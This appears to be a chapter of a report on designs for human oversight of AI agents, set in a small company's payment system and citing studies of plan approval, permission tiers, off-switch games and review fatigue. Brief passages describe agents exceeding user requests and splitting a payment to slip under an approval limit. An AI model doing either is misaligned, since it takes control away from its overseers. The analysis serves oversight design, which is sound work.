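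| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Consider other evidence, or claim to | Real review where regulators examine outcomes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Add controls and train overseers | Better supervision, but little protection for advisory products |
| UK act of 2025 | Automate and handle complaints | Fewer nominal reviewers, and less approval beforehand |
| California privacy rules | Train a reviewer and give her authority | Some protection, with review of uncertain quality |
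| California dismissal law | Corroborate from the software's own data | A person stays, but may repeat the software's error |
| FDA exemption | Sell advice and show the reasons for it | Strong protection, with no check on how doctors use it |
| Utah's trials | Show that doctors agree with the system | Approval ends if the trial succeeds |

The FDA exemption gives advisory sellers the clearest advantage, but that advantage shrinks as the market grows, because getting a device through regulation is largely a one-off cost. Suppose it costs $10 million and an autonomous product saves $1 per prescription in doctors' time. A company that expects to handle one million prescriptions will keep selling advice, while one that expects 100 million will pay for approval and remove the doctor. The exemption also gives advisory sellers no protection if the FDA decides not to enforce the rules against an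 autonomous rival.

California's dismissal law works differently because an employer has to pay for corroboration each time it relies primarily on software to dismiss someone. A large employer therefore can't make the cost per dismissal negligible by spreading it over more dismissals. If the state restored the independent investigation from the earlier draft, or tested reviewers with planted errors, the employer would also be paying for a review that could find the broken scanner.

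## Designs between advice and full autonomy

A law can make a company pay for human review, but reviewing every step takes more time than most customers want to spend. Developers have therefore looked for ways to ask people less often while keeping them involved. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they already combined setting limits on an agent beforehand, working out its plan with it, watching it run and reviewing the result.

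In the small company, four designs of this kind would work as follows:

| Design | What the clerk does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Approves a plan to pay all matched invoices on Friday and query the rest | No money leaves |
| Approval of costly actions | Approves payments above €1,000 or to new accounts | Small payments leave, others wait |
| Stop and ask | Answers when the software is unsure | Payments it is sure of leave, others wait |
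| Review and undo | Reads a list afterwards and reverses mistakes | All payments leave |

The first three designs give the software partial autonomy, meaning it acts alone in some cases and must ask a person in others. Review and undo puts the clerk on the loop, because the software acts without waiting for her approval.

### Approving the plan

A plan gives the clerk one decision instead of dozens and shows her what the steps are for, which may help explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied how plans affect safety in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Computer-use agents operate websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. In the experiment, 48 people supervised these agents on live websites, using four oversight strategies that differed in how they divided the work and how closely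 they involved the person.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at correcting such actions as much once they were visible. No strategy scored best on every participant rating. Whether people intervened seemed to depend partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. Plan approval may therefore prevent problematic actions without making supervisors much better at noticing those that occur later. The sample is small for a comparison of four strategies, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

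A good plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising agents, describes this as part of the "goal-plan-execution gap", where errors can enter both when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene while it acted, some could do both, and some could do neither. In one travel task, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when participants had neither option, 3% when they could only edit the plan, and 22–23% when they could intervene while it acted.

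Editing helped when the plan was badly flawed. In one task, the agent put two transactions into a single step and carried out only one, so it always failed when people couldn't edit the plan and succeeded in 10–13% of cases when they could. But in three tasks where the original plan was perfect, people's edits lowered its average score from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants also found it hard to tell good plans from flawed ones. Their trust matched the plan's quality in at least 75% of cases when the plan was good, but in at most 27% when it was flawed.

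People who could both edit the agent's plan and intervene needed about ten more minutes in a study meant to last 30. Average success was 56% with full involvement and 54% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newer agents probably write better plans, so human edits would be less likely to improve a plan and more likely to make it worse.

### Approval only for costly or irreversible actions

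Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked for approval just for those would rarely interrupt anyone. Several companies already sort actions this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, which asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can also hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action as well as accept or refuse it.

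*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the level of control to the task. It recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as trading shares or sending an e-mail, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the e-mail. It also considers how easily someone can verify the result, since a mathematical proof requires less trust in its producer than open-ended research does.

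A designer can often make an action reversible instead of asking a person to approve it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task permits them. The small company could hold every payment until the next morning so that it could still be cancelled, and the delay would make little difference for an invoice due in 30 days.

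The weak point is deciding which actions a person must review. With a limit of €1,000, an agent could pay the €4,200 invoice in five instalments of €840, and the clerk would never see it. Categories based on consequences are harder to get round, but software must be able to recognise the consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the name, description and inputs of each tool an agent can use. In a simulation that banned one category of action at a time, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones may cause fewer errors.

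Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better when software asks for their approval less often. In a simulated day, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant that attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request, to the user for approval. People in a third group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

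| | Approve everything | AI model chooses what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excesses blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI model asked for approval of all seven actions that the task did not require and only three of the 11 that it did. People who saw just those ten requests blocked no more of the unnecessary actions than people who saw all 18. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. However, the session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for approval fatigue to develop.

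People who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excesses that reached them. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between it and the group with the AI model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt similarly in control, so a company can't tell from users' impressions which design protects them.

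### When an agent should ask

A rule based on the size of a payment doesn't account for the software's confidence that the payment is right. Microsoft's computer-using agent can be set to ask a named person when it needs confirmation or more information. A company using such a system also has to decide whether the agent keeps waiting if that person doesn't answer or goes ahead after, say, an hour, which would leave the person only on the loop.

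*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when it is worthwhile for a robot to ask a person before acting. The robot is designed to do what is best for her but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always knows what is best for her and chooses accordingly, waiting is never worse than acting at once. She would switch the robot off only if the action would be bad for her, so the robot has no reason to stop her.

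People make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The values are then:

acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

asking = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

Switching off is worth 0, so asking is best as long as *e* is below about 0.43. Even a poor reviewer improves on a robot this unsure. A more reliable robot needs a much better one:

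| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Ask | Asking is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | *e* is below 0.095 |

More confident agents therefore gain less from asking fallible people. A perfect reviewer adds 6 in the first row but only 1 in the second. Asking takes no time in the model, but if each question reduced the payoff by more than 1, the second robot should act without asking, even with a perfect reviewer available.

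Real reviewers approve bad actions and refuse good ones at different rates. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the second row, if a reviewer caught the same share of bad actions and never refused a good one, asking her would be worth 8.64, compared with 8.5 for acting. If she refused 2% of the good actions, asking would be worse than acting.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous in an agent that overrates itself. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right but believes the figure is 95%, and its reviewer errs 20% of the time. The agent estimates that asking is worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. The true averages are 3.2 for asking and −2 for acting. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that current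 models tend towards such overconfidence. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, while the assistant knows which one the code suits. All combinations are equally likely:

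| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, which gives an average result of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code does little harm on the wrong machine. If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, she could make every decision herself and lose nothing. This is a reason to show the clerk "charged 12, delivered 10" when asking whether to pay.

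A separate alarm can signal when an agent needs help, so the agent need not judge its own reliability. *CURA* (2026) tests an alarm that monitors a computer-use agent and calls in a supervisor, another AI model, when signs of trouble pass a set level. Of the 69 tasks that set off the alarm, 46 failed when the agent retried them with the supervisor's help. Of the other 292, only 2 failed. The alarm was good at finding the tasks that needed attention, and the system performed as well as one that used the supervisor about twice as much. But two-thirds of the flagged tasks still failed, and the experiment doesn't show whether a human supervisor would have done better.

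### Reviewing afterwards and undoing mistakes

If the clerk reviews payments after the software sends them, nobody waits for her, and she can read a week's payments together. This makes some errors easier to see, such as two payments for the same boxes that may each look correct alone.

Reviewing a payment after it is made is worth less than approving it beforehand, and the difference is the money the company cannot recover. In the earlier calculation, reviewing a payment beforehand was worth $2.50 and cost $0.50. If the clerk catches the same share of bad payments afterwards and the bank recovers 80% of the money, her review is worth $2.00. If the bank recovers only 10%, her review is worth $0.25, which is less than it costs. Other actions, such as disclosing a password or sending a message to a customer, may be impossible to reverse.

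Catching the same share afterwards is also hard, because an agent's record can be long and tedious to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a clearer display of what an agent had done in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned him from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

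*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studies programmers checking agents' work that contains planted defects. It distinguishes three things that such findings can confuse: how careful the programmers thought they were, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed the defect. Only the last shows whether oversight was effective. A company that surveys its reviewers or counts the files they open may conclude that its oversight is excellent even when reviewers miss defects.

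### Remedies for weak review

All four designs leave a person with something to review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down people's ability to oversee it, and they list ways to help reviewers do it well. Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before they can approve. The clerk might have to enter the amount she would pay before seeing the software's figure, or name the assumption behind her approval. Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between working with and without AI. Regular practice without AI preserves the skills they need to judge its work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

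Researchers have tested friction more directly than the other remedies, with mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own opinion first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation and unaided practice but give no figures for how much either raises a reviewer's catch rate. Their new proposals include tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and checking whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

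These remedies take time. If friction adds 20 seconds to each of 1,000 monthly payments, the clerk loses five and a half hours a month. If she approves only the 20 largest payments, she loses less than seven minutes, so friction is much easier to combine with partial autonomy than with approval of every step. Matching invoices by hand for half a day a week takes a tenth of her working time, and radiologists would need far more practice than that, according to the model of their skills described earlier.

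Tomašev and colleagues add a limit borrowed from management, the "span of control", or the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They want companies to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number and expect it to vary with the task and with how much reliability the company is willing to pay for.

### Whether each exemption leads to another

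A common objection to partial autonomy is that it won't stay partial. A company might exempt payments below €1,000 from human approval, and after six months without problems, somebody proposes raising the limit to €5,000. The figures from Claude Code fit this pattern, since standing permissions spread steadily before Anthropic changed the default. The Singapore Consensus reports a similar concern from Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it. Expanding autonomy also takes little technical work, because a partly autonomous payment system already has the bank connection that an advisory one lacks.

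One argument for partial autonomy is that people keep a safeguard more readily when it costs little. Suppose the clerk's review costs $0.50 for each of 1,000 monthly payments, or $500. If she instead spends five minutes on each of the 20 largest, at $60 an hour, the review costs $100. A rival that drops human approval then saves $100 instead of $500. In the first of the two-firm games, a firm gained 1 by abandoning the advice-only design while its rival kept it. If partial autonomy reduced that gain in the same proportion, to 0.2, any expected penalty above 0.2 would deter a firm from being the first to drop the remaining approvals. Partial autonomy would then be more stable under competition than advice alone, although it is easier to give up from inside the company.

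Raising the limit below which payments need no approval is sensible when the software makes fewer errors. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a $5 review by a clerk who catches half of the bad payments is worth its cost for amounts above $10,000, assuming that a bad payment loses the whole amount. If the software improves until one in 100,000 is bad, the break-even amount rises to $1 million. However, six months without a complaint isn't good evidence that the error rate has fallen, because suppliers who receive too much money rarely complain. To find out, the company would have to keep checking a random sample of the payments that no longer need approval.
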